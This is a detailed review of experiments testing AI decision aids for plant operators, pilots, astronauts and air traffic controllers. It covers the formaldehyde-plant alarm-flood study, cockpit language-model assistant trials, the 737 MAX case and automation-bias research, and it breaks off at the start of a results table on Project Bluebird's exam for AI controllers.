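The formaldehyde-plant experiment is the best one to examine closely. It added an AI to an interface that already had better alarms and on-screen procedures, and one of its scenarios was an alarm flood. Several papers report its results, and they do not always agree. Together, they suggest that the AI helped people deal with simple faults much faster, but did not help them in the flood and may have worsened their performance there.

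### Four groups and three scenarios

In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), 92 volunteers, mostly chemical-engineering students, watched a five-minute video and then trained for 30 to 45 minutes. The first of the four groups of 23 had white alarms and a paper booklet of procedures. The second had the same booklet and alarms colored yellow, orange or red by priority. The third read the procedures on screen, and the fourth also had the AI.

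All participants worked through three scenarios in the same order. In the first, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to set the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed. The participant had to switch to a slow-starting backup and reduce the pump's power in the meantime to keep the pressure from falling too far.

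Only the third scenario was an alarm flood. A cooling-water fault threatened to overheat the reactor, and nobody could repair the fault from the control room. The participant had to call a supervisor, who sent a field operator, and then keep the reactor's temperature under control until the scenario ended after 18 minutes. This scenario therefore tested how well people under pressure could control a reactor more than how well they could diagnose a fault.

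### How the AI produced its advice

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI with two parts. The first is an *influence diagram*, a network that links the plant's variables, the operator's possible decisions and the cost of each outcome. The team based the diagram's probabilities largely on the physics of the plant. The second part uses *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns by trial and error, to supply exact control settings.

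The diagram detects a fault by looking for readings that do not fit together:

conflict = log[(P(reading 1) × P(reading 2) × …) ÷ P(all the readings together)]

A positive value means the readings occur together less often than they would if unrelated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the nitrogen control is on automatic 90% of the time, the flow is low 5% of the time, and both are true 0.1% of the time. The conflict is log(0.045 ÷ 0.001), or about 3.8. The software then adds a possible fault to the calculation, such as a failed control valve. If that fault has a probability of 0.1% and would produce both readings 90% of the time, the conflict becomes log(0.000045 ÷ 0.0009), or about −3.0. A negative value means the fault explains the readings.

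Next, the software predicts the plant's state for each of the following 10 minutes. It compares the possible actions by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. These values include a cost of about $1 million for a tank explosion. In the first scenario, the best action was to set the nitrogen flow by hand to between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour, and the reinforcement-learning part narrowed this to 5.6. If the reinforcement-learning figure had fallen outside the range, the operator would have seen only the range.

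The advice appeared in a box on the right-hand screen. The box gave the name of the fault, its possible consequences and a short list of steps. Abbas and colleagues report that a button blinked whenever the advice changed. Participants could ignore the box and use the full procedures instead.

The team built the diagram around the three test scenarios, so the experiment shows how people perform when the AI's designers have anticipated the fault. The team found it infeasible to model the whole process for the flood, so it used a smaller model. The team did not test deliberately wrong advice, but in the second scenario the software first wrongly identified the control valve as the cause, then identified the failed nitrogen supply when it checked again 10 seconds later.

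### Faster responses to simple faults

In the two simpler scenarios, the fairest comparison is between the AI group and the group with the same interface but no AI. Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured reaction time from the start of the fault until the participant switched the nitrogen valve to manual. Reaction time averaged 276 seconds without the AI and 107 seconds with it in the first scenario, and 267 seconds without it and 63 seconds with it in the second.

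These gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Amazu and colleagues analysed 87 of the 92 participants and reported p-values that round to 0.000, meaning they are below 0.0005, for reaction time and recovery time in both scenarios. They ran 96 tests across the three pairs of neighbouring groups, and these p-values are still below the strict Bonferroni threshold for that many tests, about 0.00052.

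Some of the time saved probably came from earlier warning, because timing started at the fault and the AI could flag it before the first alarm. An early-warning display without a recommendation might have saved part of the same time. Not everyone acted on the early advice. In the first scenario, the standard deviation of the AI group's times was 131 seconds, more than their average, so some people must have reacted almost at once and others much later.

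The AI did not measurably reduce the share of people who failed (p = 1 in both scenarios). In the first scenario, nearly everyone succeeded with or without the AI, so there was little room for improvement. In the second, plant consequences were less severe with the AI (p = 0.004), so the faster response had some practical value. But saving three minutes is less useful when people already handle the fault well.

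### What happened in the flood

Colouring the alarms by priority brought the clearest improvement in the flood. People with coloured alarms failed less often than people with white ones (p = 0.034) and kept the reactor under control for longer, which Amazu and colleagues call survival time (p = 0.002). The number of alarms did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the benefit probably came from making the important alarms easier to find. Moving the procedures from paper to screen made no significant difference to errors (p = 0.555).

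Adding the AI made no significant difference to errors either (p = 0.176), but this is weak evidence that it had no effect. With 21 people in each group, that p-value implies a gap of about four or five people, or roughly 20 percentage points. If the AI group did worse, the true harm could be between zero and about 45 points.

Survival times suggest that the AI group did do worse. Average survival time in the flood was 788 seconds without the AI and 680 seconds with it, so the AI group lost control of the reactor almost two minutes sooner. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report these averages as response times and discuss the shorter one as if it were a faster response, but Amazu and colleagues define response time in this scenario as survival time. The difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06 in one paper and 0.08 in the other). A 95% confidence interval for the AI's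 effect on survival time runs from a loss of about four minutes to a gain of less than half a minute.

Amazu and colleagues also fitted two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success in the flood:

- A Bayesian network puts the chances at 22% for the baseline group, 52% with prioritised alarms, 36% with on-screen procedures as well, and 31% with the AI too.
- A logistic regression puts them at 31%, 38%, 43% and 45%, respectively, which makes the AI group the best.

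The regression is less credible than the Bayesian network for ranking the four groups. It treats the groups as steps on a scale with a single coefficient, which assumes that each added tool changes the odds of failure in the same direction. It therefore cannot show that the second group did best. The Bayesian network treats each group separately, although the five-point gap it gives between the last two groups is smaller than the p-value of 0.176 implies.

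The AI worked well in two scenarios but failed to help in the third, where its smaller model may have given worse advice. The advice also changed with the reactor's temperature, and Abbas and colleagues found that participants had difficulty following it precisely. They suggest that the software should allow for the time a person takes to act. Advice that would work if applied immediately could be wrong 30 seconds later. People may also have been too busy to read the box, or tired, since the flood always came last.

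Running the AI alone in the same scenario would distinguish between some of these explanations. If it kept the reactor cool by itself, the problem would lie in passing its advice to a person. If it didn't, the team would need to improve the advice before testing it with operators again.

### How far to trust the tests

The benefit of coloured alarms is less certain than it would be if the p-value came from a single test, because the experiment ran 96. About five of those tests would be expected to give a p-value below 0.05 even if none of the experiment's additions had any effect. The result for errors (p = 0.034) would not remain significant after a correction for even the three comparisons of error rates in the flood. The result for survival time is stronger, and remains significant when Holm's method is applied to the nine flood tests that compare coloured and white alarms.

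The accuracy results are even weaker because Amazu and colleagues filled six missing values with zeros, which count as perfect scores. A few false perfect scores could affect a comparison between groups of 21 to 23 people. This casts doubt on the findings that the AI improved accuracy in the second scenario and that people with white alarms made more accurate adjustments in the flood. Times and error rates had no missing values.

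The written conclusions also depart from the tables in several places:

- The text credits the AI with shorter recovery times in all three scenarios, but the flood had no recovery time, because only a field operator could repair the fault.
- The summary table marks the AI group's shorter survival time as a significant difference, although its p-value is 0.06.
- The text first reports a nearly significant increase in alarms with on-screen procedures in the first scenario, then describes the same result as a reduction.

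Finally, the tests compare only neighbouring groups, so none compares the AI group directly with the baseline group or with the group that had coloured alarms and paper procedures. They therefore don't directly show whether a plant with white alarms and paper procedures should buy the whole package or just recolour its alarms. The Bayesian network's estimates favour recolouring, the cheaper option, but they are too uncertain to base the choice on. The plant could test both options in its own simulator.

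### Did the AI reduce situation awareness?

The papers contradict one another on whether the AI improves situation awareness. The abstract of *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* lists higher awareness among the results, but the paper's results section reports lower awareness with the AI. Mietkiewicz and colleagues also report a loss, using largely the same experiment.

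The disagreement comes partly from the measures used. Mietkiewicz and colleagues found no significant difference on SART, the self-rating scale, but clearly lower scores on SPAM-style questions asked while the plant was running. These results are compatible, because someone who follows good advice may feel well informed without being able to explain what is happening.

However, participants did not all answer the same questions. Those without the AI had to say which alarm to check first and why, then explain what had caused an alarm and what they planned to do. According to Amazu and colleagues, the AI group instead had to say what the AI's advice was about, and whether it was clear what to do and why. The researchers scored the answers from 1 to 5, but the questions differed too much for the scores to show which group understood the plant better.

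The third question is better evidence because its wording was the same in every group. After participants had acted, a researcher asked what they thought would change in the plant and why. The AI group's score for this stage was significantly lower. This suggests that participants with the AI were really less able to predict what the plant would do, although they may have reached the question at a different point in the fault. The researchers could also see who had the AI, which may have influenced their scoring.

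Abbas and colleagues report that people in the AI group who followed the advice more closely had higher awareness scores. They take this as a sign that using the AI well improves awareness. But two of the AI group's three questions were about the advice itself, so anyone who had read it carefully would probably score well.

Averaging could also hide a change. Abbas and colleagues rescaled each measure to a 0–1 range within each scenario, then averaged each person's scores across the three scenarios. If the AI raised awareness by 0.1 in each of the two simple scenarios and lowered it by 0.2 in the flood (invented numbers), the average would show no change, even though the AI had reduced awareness when it mattered most.

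The scoring may also be wrong, because Abbas and colleagues print the SART formula as demand minus supply, which leaves out understanding. If they calculated scores that way, a lower score would be better, and the AI group's lower score would not show a loss of awareness. If the formula is only a misprint, the lower score does show a loss of awareness, as they report.

The papers do not count participants consistently either. Mietkiewicz and colleagues list 48 people, 23 without the AI and 25 with it. Abbas and colleagues give the same group sizes but a total of 47. For the performance results, Mietkiewicz and colleagues say they used 21 people per group. But if the simulator recorded times in whole seconds, most of their published averages are possible with 23 people and impossible with 21. These discrepancies probably would not reverse the large gains in speed, but they could change a borderline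 result.

The claim that the AI reduced workload is also weak. The overall NASA-TLX score did not differ significantly (p = 0.59). Of the six scales, only frustration was lower with the AI (p = 0.04), and that result would not be significant after correcting for six tests. Mietkiewicz and colleagues also cite a lower heart rate, but that difference was borderline.

Eye-tracking maps show that some participants in the AI group looked mainly at the advice, some looked only at the procedures, and others checked one against the other. The group's average therefore measures the effect of giving people the AI, which a plant would want to know before buying it, but not the effect of following the advice.

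### Predicting failure from the logs

Software that could predict a failure from an operator's actions could alert a supervisor in time. Amazu and colleagues tried to make such predictions from the formaldehyde logs, which a control system can record without cameras or sensors on the operator. Their models used the scenario, the group, and measures such as the number of alarms, the number of displays the operator opened and the response time.

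| Model | Runs classified correctly | Failures found | Share of predicted failures that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 89.5% | 77.8% | 83.8% |
| Logistic regression | 86% | 71% | 76.9% |

These figures are less impressive than they look, because about 72% of the runs succeeded, so a rule that always predicted success would be right 72% of the time. A rule that predicted failure in every flood and success otherwise would be right about 82% of the time, by the network's own estimates. The behavioural data therefore added perhaps seven or eight percentage points to that.

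Some of the data would also be unavailable when a warning was needed. The models count all the alarms in a run, including those that sound because the person is already failing. In the flood, response time is the time of the last action before the temperature spikes, so the analyst can calculate it only after the person has lost control. The models therefore mostly show, after a run, whether it looks like a failure. To test prediction, the analyst should use only data logged by a fixed time, such as five minutes after the first alarm. The analyst should also keep each person's three runs together, either in the data used to build the model or in the data used to test it.

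When Amazu and colleagues added questionnaires on workload and situation awareness to the log data, their regression was no more accurate (84%, compared with 86% for the logs alone). Researchers may therefore learn as much about who will fail from logs that are recorded anyway as from questionnaires. The score on SART, the situation awareness questionnaire, was a strong predictor, but participants filled it in after the run, when they knew how well they had done.

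Abbas and colleagues went further, using a *hidden Markov model*, which treats a sequence of readings as produced by a few states that nobody observes directly. One of the model's three states corresponded to failure. They report 95.8% accuracy in the flood and say the model could predict failures well in advance.

That percentage matches 46 correct answers out of 48, and the two groups total 48 people. If the researchers calculated it that way, they tested the model on the same people they used to build it, which usually makes a model look better than it is. The percentage also matches 23 out of 24, which could be a separate test group. In either case, a plant would need to know how early the warnings came and how often they were false, because a false warning during an alarm flood gives the supervisor one more alarm to deal with.

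Amazu and colleagues describe a study at Halden in which software classified workload from speech, alarms and operators' actions. The number of alarms and how much operators interacted with the displays were again among the most important signals. The software was right 61% of the time for data from crews, and 72% on average when the researchers trained it for a single operator. The improvement suggests that people show strain in different ways, so a model built from students may work poorly for a plant's own operators.

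### Nuclear and petrochemical experiments

Errors fell more clearly in Hsieh and colleagues' 2012 nuclear study with 32 graduate students. Their tool helped people choose the right procedure for an abnormal event by comparing the plant's symptoms with a database and filtering out irrelevant information. The students, who had to pass a qualification test before the experiment, were faster and more accurate with the tool and reported less mental workload. Mietkiewicz and colleagues point out that the study did not measure situation awareness, so it can't show whether the students understood the event better or just found the right procedure sooner.

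The task also differed from the formaldehyde flood. The students only had to identify the right procedure, while participants in the flood had to keep adjusting a reactor for many minutes, so one good recommendation was not enough. A copilot that identifies a procedure could therefore pass the first kind of test and fail the second.

A more recent nuclear system, described by Kang and Lee in 2022, prioritises tasks and updates its guidance during the first stage of an emergency. According to Abbas and colleagues, it cut the number of tasks by 95% in test scenarios. The number of errors might not fall in proportion, because the remaining 5% of tasks could be the difficult ones.

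*The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) reports Halden's main experiment on alarm displays. O'Hara, Brown and colleagues varied how the alarms looked, how many the system filtered out, and whether operators could still see the less important ones. Six two-person professional crews each completed 16 trials. No crew performed deficiently in any condition, but the operators' comments identified strengths and weaknesses in each design.

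That result is reassuring about the crews, but it makes the designs hard to rank, because trained operators can often compensate for a poor display by working harder or looking elsewhere. A test of alarm prioritisation may need more severe scenarios with professionals than with students to show any difference in errors between designs.

Other studies with qualified operators have also been small. One in an ethylene plant had 11 operators, and a nuclear study of alarm reduction had eight. Even if every operator works both with and without an aid, a study of 11 people has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations of the within-person change. With eight people, the threshold is about 1.2. Samples this small can reveal a large benefit or harm, but they are too small to confirm the smaller effects that student experiments suggest.

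### What the experiments have in common

The table compares the main results. Two of the aids named or predicted something for students but did not control the plant. For the second Montreal experiment, the table compares wrong advice with right advice because no group worked without an aid.

| Comparison | Participants | Time | Error | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formaldehyde plant: coloured or white alarms, flood | 23 and 22, mostly students | Reactor under control for longer with colour | Fewer failures with colour (p = 0.034) | Not compared |
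| Formaldehyde plant: AI or no AI, simple faults | 21 in each group, mostly students | Reaction about 170 to 200 seconds faster with AI | No significant difference | No significant difference overall |
| Formaldehyde plant: AI or no AI, flood | 21 in each group, mostly students | Control lost about 108 seconds sooner with AI (p = 0.06 to 0.08) | No significant difference (p = 0.176) | No significant difference overall |
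| Nuclear plant: procedure-finding tool or no tool | 32 graduate students | 25% faster with the tool | 25% fewer errors with the tool | Lower with the tool |
| Early Warning: predicted alarms or none | 61 students | 20 seconds faster with predictions | No significant difference | Not compared |
| Montreal: wrong or right diagnosis | 20 students | More than twice as long with wrong advice | 17 of 20 failed with wrong advice, 9 of 20 with right advice | No significant difference |

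Correct advice or earlier information usually makes people faster. There is much less evidence that it makes them more accurate, and that evidence comes mainly from the nuclear study, where finding the right procedure was the whole task. The speed gains come from fairly mild conditions. In the one severe test of a working AI, the speed advantage disappeared and may have reversed.

This experiment tested one flood with one fault and a simplified model, so it doesn't show that AI advice fails in alarm floods generally. But results from simple faults don't justify a supplier's claim that its copilot will help in a flood. The better-alarms arm is especially important in flood tests, because in the formaldehyde experiment a change of colour had more measurable benefit than an AI that took far more work to build.

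None of these experiments tested an assistant based on a language model. The AI in the formaldehyde experiment gave short instructions in a fixed format, and participants could not ask it to explain them. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest adding a display that shows what would happen if the operator followed the advice. A language model could explain this in words and answer the operator's other questions. This might help the operator catch a wrong diagnosis, but reading the answers would take time, and participants in the formaldehyde experiment already had trouble keeping up with much shorter advice. An experiment could test whether asking questions helps by giving two groups the same diagnosis during the same alarm flood and letting only one group ask about it.

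## Running the experiment in cockpits and air traffic control

The control-room experiments did not test language-model assistants, but pilots have now tried several in simulators and in flight. A cockpit trial can use the same arms as a plant trial. However, the aircraft keeps moving while the crew thinks, which changes the faults an experimenter can use and the results worth measuring.

### What changes in a cockpit

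| Difference from a plant | Scenario | Arms | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some phases allow only seconds | Set a separate time limit for each phase of flight | Compare a one-word instruction with a full diagnosis | Time to the first correct control input |
| Flying competes with diagnosis | Disconnect the autopilot in some runs | Keep the autopilot's state the same in every arm | Errors in speed, height and heading |
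| Two pilots have fixed roles | Give both pilots their normal duties | Assign whole crews, and vary which pilot sees the advice | Who accepts the advice and who challenges it |
| Pilots train on checklists | Include faults for which the right checklist is not obvious | Provide the normal checklists in every arm | Whether the crew picks the right checklist and skips steps |
| Few professionals are available | Fit several short faults into a session | Have each crew fly in most arms, with different faults | Differences within each crew |

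In a hypothetical take-off, an engine starts losing power at 100 knots. The aircraft gains 4 knots a second and the pilots must decide whether to stop before it reaches 140 knots, so they have 10 seconds. An AI copilot that takes three seconds to detect the fault and four to describe it in a sentence leaves them three seconds. If it only said "Stop", they would have about six. In cruise, the pilots might have 20 minutes to deal with the same fault, enough for a full explanation. A team should therefore report results separately for each phase of flight. For take-off, it should score what the pilots did and ask them about the cause afterwards.

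Measuring only diagnosis time can also miss a dangerous side effect. Suppose an AI copilot shortens diagnosis from 90 seconds to 60, but the pilot lets the speed fall 25 knots below target while reading the advice. The experimenter should set limits for speed, height and bank angle beforehand, and count any run that breaks them as a failure, even if the diagnosis was right.

In an airline cockpit, one pilot flies while the other monitors, talks to controllers and reads the checklists. An AI copilot that speaks aloud interrupts both pilots. One that shows text only to the monitoring pilot makes the flying pilot depend on a colleague's summary. The experiment needs a real crew, rather than one participant with a scripted colleague, to show whether the second pilot catches a wrong diagnosis.

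Pilots without the AI copilot still have checklists to work from. The most realistic wrong advice for the copilot to give is often a plausible checklist for a different fault. Participants should be qualified on the aircraft type, because pilots who don't know its procedures have more to gain from software that looks them up. Pilots also arrive at a simulator expecting something to fail, so some flights should be uneventful.

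### The 737 MAX and an incomplete test

Boeing's 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. False readings from one sensor on each plane activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in September 2019, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and take "immediate" action to relieve the force on the controls. It also assumed that they would follow the memorised procedure and would not need exceptional skill or strength. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed these assumptions. Partly because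 of them, Boeing classed the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

An experiment can test whether a response is "immediate" only if the word is defined as a number of seconds. A committee of the US House of Representatives later reported that the guidance assumed a response within four seconds, and that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator.

Boeing tested how pilots responded by moving the stabiliser (the part of the tail that MCAS controls) directly, without simulating the failed sensor. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the force on the controls. On the accident flights, the sensor failure also made the captain's control column shake, which normally warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several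 alerts at once could affect pilots' responses.

Three crews faced this combination, and each responded differently. On the Lion Air aircraft's flight before the crash, the crew countered several nose-down movements, noticed the pattern, switched off the electric trim and landed. The next crew countered the movements more than 20 times in six minutes before losing control. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim, and the electric trim seems to have been on again shortly before the crash.

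A trial has to record the state of the aircraft as well as the crew's diagnosis, because a crew can identify the right switches and still be unable to recover, as happened on the Ethiopian flight. The Boeing test shows why the experimenter should make the component itself fail and let the simulator produce every consequence. A copilot that performs well when uncommanded trim movement is the only symptom might do much worse when it also receives false speed and altitude readings.

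The NTSB's seven recommendations to the FAA included considering all possible alerts in safety assessments for the MAX and other airliners, developing methods to validate assumptions about pilots, and requiring diagnostic tools that help crews decide what to do first. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and limited how often it could act. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, with new simulator training for its pilots.

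A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law directed the FAA to require safety assessments that use realistic pilot response times. It also set a deadline after which new airliner designs would need a modern crew-alerting system. In 2022 Congress exempted the last two versions of the MAX from that deadline in return for other safety improvements. Manufacturers still need evidence of what response time is realistic. For a fault that sets off many alerts, the most direct source of that evidence is a simulator trial with all the alerts active.

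### Language-model assistants with pilots

The most dramatic results come from *A Pilot Study*, a 2025 paper by Arnold, Robertson and colleagues. The paper compared two assistants in a desktop flight simulator with 23 volunteer pilots. One was a chat assistant based on Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 language model, and could search aircraft manuals, runway data and flying videos when a pilot asked it a question. The other, LISA, monitored the aircraft's instruments, compared the flight with past accidents and gave short alerts without being asked.

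Each pilot flew a heavily loaded light aircraft, a Beech G36, from the mountain airport at Telluride, Colorado, on a simulated 39°C day. On the first flight, the engine reached only 2,500 revolutions a minute, below the minimum of 2,650, and the correct response was to abandon the take-off. On the second, the engine worked, but the wind favoured a runway that led into a canyon, and the handbook called for flaps up, contrary to what most pilots learn. The pilot then had to climb to 14,500 feet.

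| Outcome | Chat assistant | LISA |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned the take-off, first flight | 0% | 80% |
| Climbed safely, second flight | 36% | 100% |

Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but the trial had no unaided arm and cannot show what caused them. LISA gave short, unprompted advice and warned of the hazards in these scenarios, including the dangerous runway and the flap setting. A printed card with the same warnings might have worked nearly as well. A follow-up should include one arm with that card and another in which LISA's alerts are wrong, because these results don't measure over-reliance on it.

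Arnold and colleagues also attribute two crashes directly to the chat assistant. Nine of the 11 pilots given the assistant did not use it on the second flight. The two who did received wrong advice about the flaps and crashed. The advice probably made things worse, because it confirmed a mistake that many pilots were already inclined to make. But if the 36% success rate means that four of the 11 succeeded, five of the nine who did not use the assistant also crashed. With only two users, the trial cannot establish that either would have survived without it.

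Newer models still make similar errors, though they may know more about flaps. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), language-model agents worked alone on aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit. They skipped steps in repeated runs and made mistakes where general flying knowledge conflicted with the particular aircraft's requirements. Those mistakes would make good wrong-advice trials, because a pilot trained mostly on other aircraft might find them convincing.

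Pilots have also tested an assistant in a real jet. Beach (2026), in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*, describes how 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew two scenarios in a Learjet 25, once with the assistant and once without. The assistant runs on an iPad and searches checklists and manuals for guidance. The researchers used a full-motion simulator for failures too dangerous to test in flight. They wanted to measure workload, decision-making and the diagnosis of hard-to-interpret failures.

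In January 2026 the researchers were still analysing the results. With 24 people flying in both conditions, the trial has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.6 standard deviations of the within-person change. Test pilots are trained to probe unfamiliar equipment, so they may question the assistant more than airline pilots would. The team had already built a new version that talks to pilots and can process visual input, which will need its own test.

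A third experiment suggests that guidance can increase errors. In *AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), eight licensed pilots worked through a helicopter's preflight checklist in virtual reality. A headset sensor measured blood oxygen in the front of the brain, and software classified each pilot's mental load. A language model then chose whether to guide the pilot with text, speech or a translucent hand pointing at the controls. Each pilot also worked with randomly chosen guidance and, separately, with only the paper checklist and error alerts.

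The abstract reports shorter completion times with the adaptive system than with the checklist, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.30). Pilots made about 36% fewer errors with the checklist alone than with the adaptive guidance (p = 0.023). Wen and colleagues suggest that guidance may have made pilots less attentive. Pilots made about as many errors with randomly chosen guidance as with adaptive guidance, which fits that explanation.

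The evidence that the system improved mental load is weaker than its p-values (below 0.001) suggest. The standard errors are so small that the analysis must have used thousands of sensor readings from at most eight people. The task was also a routine check on the ground. A system that made pilots less attentive there could still help in an emergency, or it could do more harm.

These assistants differ in how much data they receive about the aircraft. The iPad assistant searches documents, while *LeRAAT* (2025) describes a prototype that also receives live flight data and weather from the X-Plane simulator. An assistant with live data can detect a fault that the pilot hasn't mentioned, but it can also present a failed sensor's reading as correct. A trial could give two groups the same assistant, connect it to the instruments for only one group, and include a sensor failure.

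### Automation bias and the second pilot

Psychologists documented pilots' over-reliance on automation long before language models. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka began studying *automation bias*, their term for people's tendency to use automated cues instead of looking for information themselves. They distinguished *omission errors*, in which people miss a problem because the automation did not report it, from *commission errors*, in which they follow automation that is wrong.

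In a 1998 experiment, they and their colleagues had 25 airline pilots fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed without warning. The pilots missed about 55% of these failures. When a message falsely reported an engine fire, nearly all of them shut the engine down, although the other engine instruments looked normal. Many later remembered signs of fire that had never appeared, much as the students in the AutoCAMS experiments remembered a normal nitrogen flow.

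In 2001, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues compared professional crews with pilots flying alone and found that automation bias persisted in the crews. Training about the bias and on-screen prompts to verify the automation had no measurable effect. Experimenters should therefore measure how often the second pilot catches wrong advice instead of assuming that a crew will catch it.

An airline that removed the second pilot would lose help with the workload as well as a check on errors. In an experiment published in 2017, NASA had 36 airline pilots fly a Boeing 737 simulator in pairs and alone, both in normal flights and with system failures. Pilots flying alone reported significantly higher workload and judged the flights less safe, particularly when systems failed. They were using a cockpit designed for two, so the result does not show how they would do in one designed for a single pilot and an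 AI copilot, but it does provide a baseline that such a cockpit would need to improve on.

*Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes simulator tests of a virtual co-pilot and a remote co-pilot with 14 airline pilots. The pilots gave both systems positive feedback, which is a reason to develop them further but doesn't show that one pilot with either system would be as safe as two pilots.

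A later DLR study compares flights with and without an assistant called AIR-DA. DLR (2025) reports that 21 commercial pilots took part in September and October 2025. They flew three situations (taxi and take-off, cruise, and preparation for landing), each once with AIR-DA and once without, according to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their strategic decisions, and assessed their workload and situation awareness. The team was still evaluating the data when CORDIS described the study. The results will be easier to interpret if the team counterbalanced the order of the flights and changed the problem for the second one.

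DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* describes four flights in May 2025 that tested the EU-backed DARWIN project's digital co-pilot in a four-seat aircraft. Four test pilots acted out drowsiness, incapacitation and passengers' medical emergencies. When they simulated incapacitation, the system started an emergency landing procedure. The flights were useful engineering tests, but they can't show whether the alerts would rouse a pilot who was actually drowsy.

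### Support for diversion decisions

Pilots usually have more time to choose where to land after a failure or a medical emergency than to decide whether to reject a take-off, and several airports may be acceptable. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) describes a study with 32 professional pilots that compared two kinds of AI support for this choice. In *recommendation-centric* support, the AI proposes an airport and the pilot reasons backward to check whether it makes sense. In *continuous support*, the system supplies information throughout the flight as the pilot develops an understanding of the options.

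Continuous support helped pilots reason forward from the situation and consider things outside the system's limits. Adding recommendations also helped them decide faster, but could disrupt their forward reasoning. This suggests giving pilots the relevant information before anything goes wrong and adding a recommendation in an emergency, so that they can compare the recommendation with what they already know.

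A trial of that design needs four main arms: no AI, continuous support alone, recommendations alone, and both together. Some runs should include a recommendation that doesn't account for something the pilot could discover, such as a passenger's need for a particular hospital. If pilots with continuous support reject these recommendations more often, without rejecting more good ones, their forward reasoning has made them better judges of the advice. If they only decide faster, recommendations alone might be enough.

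Scoring also changes, because there is often no single right answer. Before the trial, several experienced pilots who will not take part could classify each airport as acceptable or unacceptable for each scenario. The analyst would then count unacceptable choices and record fuel and flying time separately. Scoring pilots on agreement with the AI's first choice would penalize a pilot who found a better airport.

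### Anomaly assistants in spacecraft

On the way to Mars, a crew dealing with a spacecraft fault would have to wait for advice from Earth. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes NASA simulations in a mock deep-space habitat with communication delays of up to 300 seconds. If the delay applies each way, a question and its answer would take at least 10 minutes at the longest setting. A spacecraft trial should reproduce this delay in every arm, because an onboard assistant would look less useful than it would be on the mission if the crew could get instant help from mission control.

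NASA has also tried such software with real crews. Over seven months, astronauts on the International Space Station used it on 22 occasions to manage a water-quality analyser and the station's support computers, while it continuously processed data from both. The trial showed that crews could run some systems with less help from the ground. But both systems were fairly contained, so the trial provides little evidence about how crews would use the software to handle a fault that spreads through a spacecraft.

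*Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (2026) describes a newer prototype that sends a crew member or a robot to inspect something the sensors cannot measure, revises its list of possible causes and leaves the response to the crew. Its developers have shown that the parts work together but have not yet tested whether people diagnose faults better with it. They suggest doing so in habitats such as CHAPEA, where NASA volunteers live for about a year as if on Mars.

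A year in a habitat would be a good way to study how reliance on the assistant changes with use, but a poor way to compare several experimental arms. CHAPEA's four crew members would share every anomaly and discuss the assistant with each other, so a year would yield roughly one observation. The team could first compare designs with many small crews in short simulations, then test the best one in the habitat.

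### Project Bluebird's examination for AI controllers

WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that in September the FAA launched SMART, an $875 million AI system that adjusts planned flights to reduce congestion, starting at three airports around Washington. Controllers still keep the aircraft apart. US officials expect SMART to reduce controllers' stress, but the controllers' union said it had no part in the design, testing or implementation and could not comment on the effect on its members. Because the launch is staged, researchers could test the effect by comparing controllers' workload at the first airports with that at similar airports still waiting for the system.

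Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS (Britain's main air traffic control provider), the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, is attempting the harder task of developing AI agents that direct aircraft themselves. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the project's agents took a version of the exam given to NATS trainees. The people in the loop were examiners, not controllers using the AI, so the test was closer to an AI-alone arm than to a copilot trial.

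The exam comes from NATS's five-month Area Basic course, which follows requirements set by Britain's aviation regulator. Trainees practise on about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional airspace called Medway. The researchers held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide which of the course's 39 practical objectives suited software. They kept safety, controlling, planning and most of coordination, but left out radio communication and human factors, which includes resilience after a mistake.

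The agents worked in BluebirdDT, a digital copy of UK airspace. The researchers checked it by replaying trainees' instructions and comparing the resulting flight paths with those from the college's simulator. Errors averaged about a quarter of a nautical mile or less horizontally and under 40 feet vertically. In the worst of the three exams, about 8% of aircraft exceeded the accepted error, and the team inspected these by hand to make sure the errors hadn't created or removed any conflicts between aircraft.

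The exam tested two agents, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows rules drawn largely from interviews with experts, while Falcon searches for efficient routes that meet safety requirements. Each agent handled three 30-minute exercises that the researchers had held back from practice. An instructor watched each run, graded every competency on a four-point scale and wrote a report. A certified assessor then considered the three reports together and judged each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. An agent needed a satisfactory grade in every competency to pass.

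| Agent and exam date | Competencies passed | Competencies failed |
|---|---|---|
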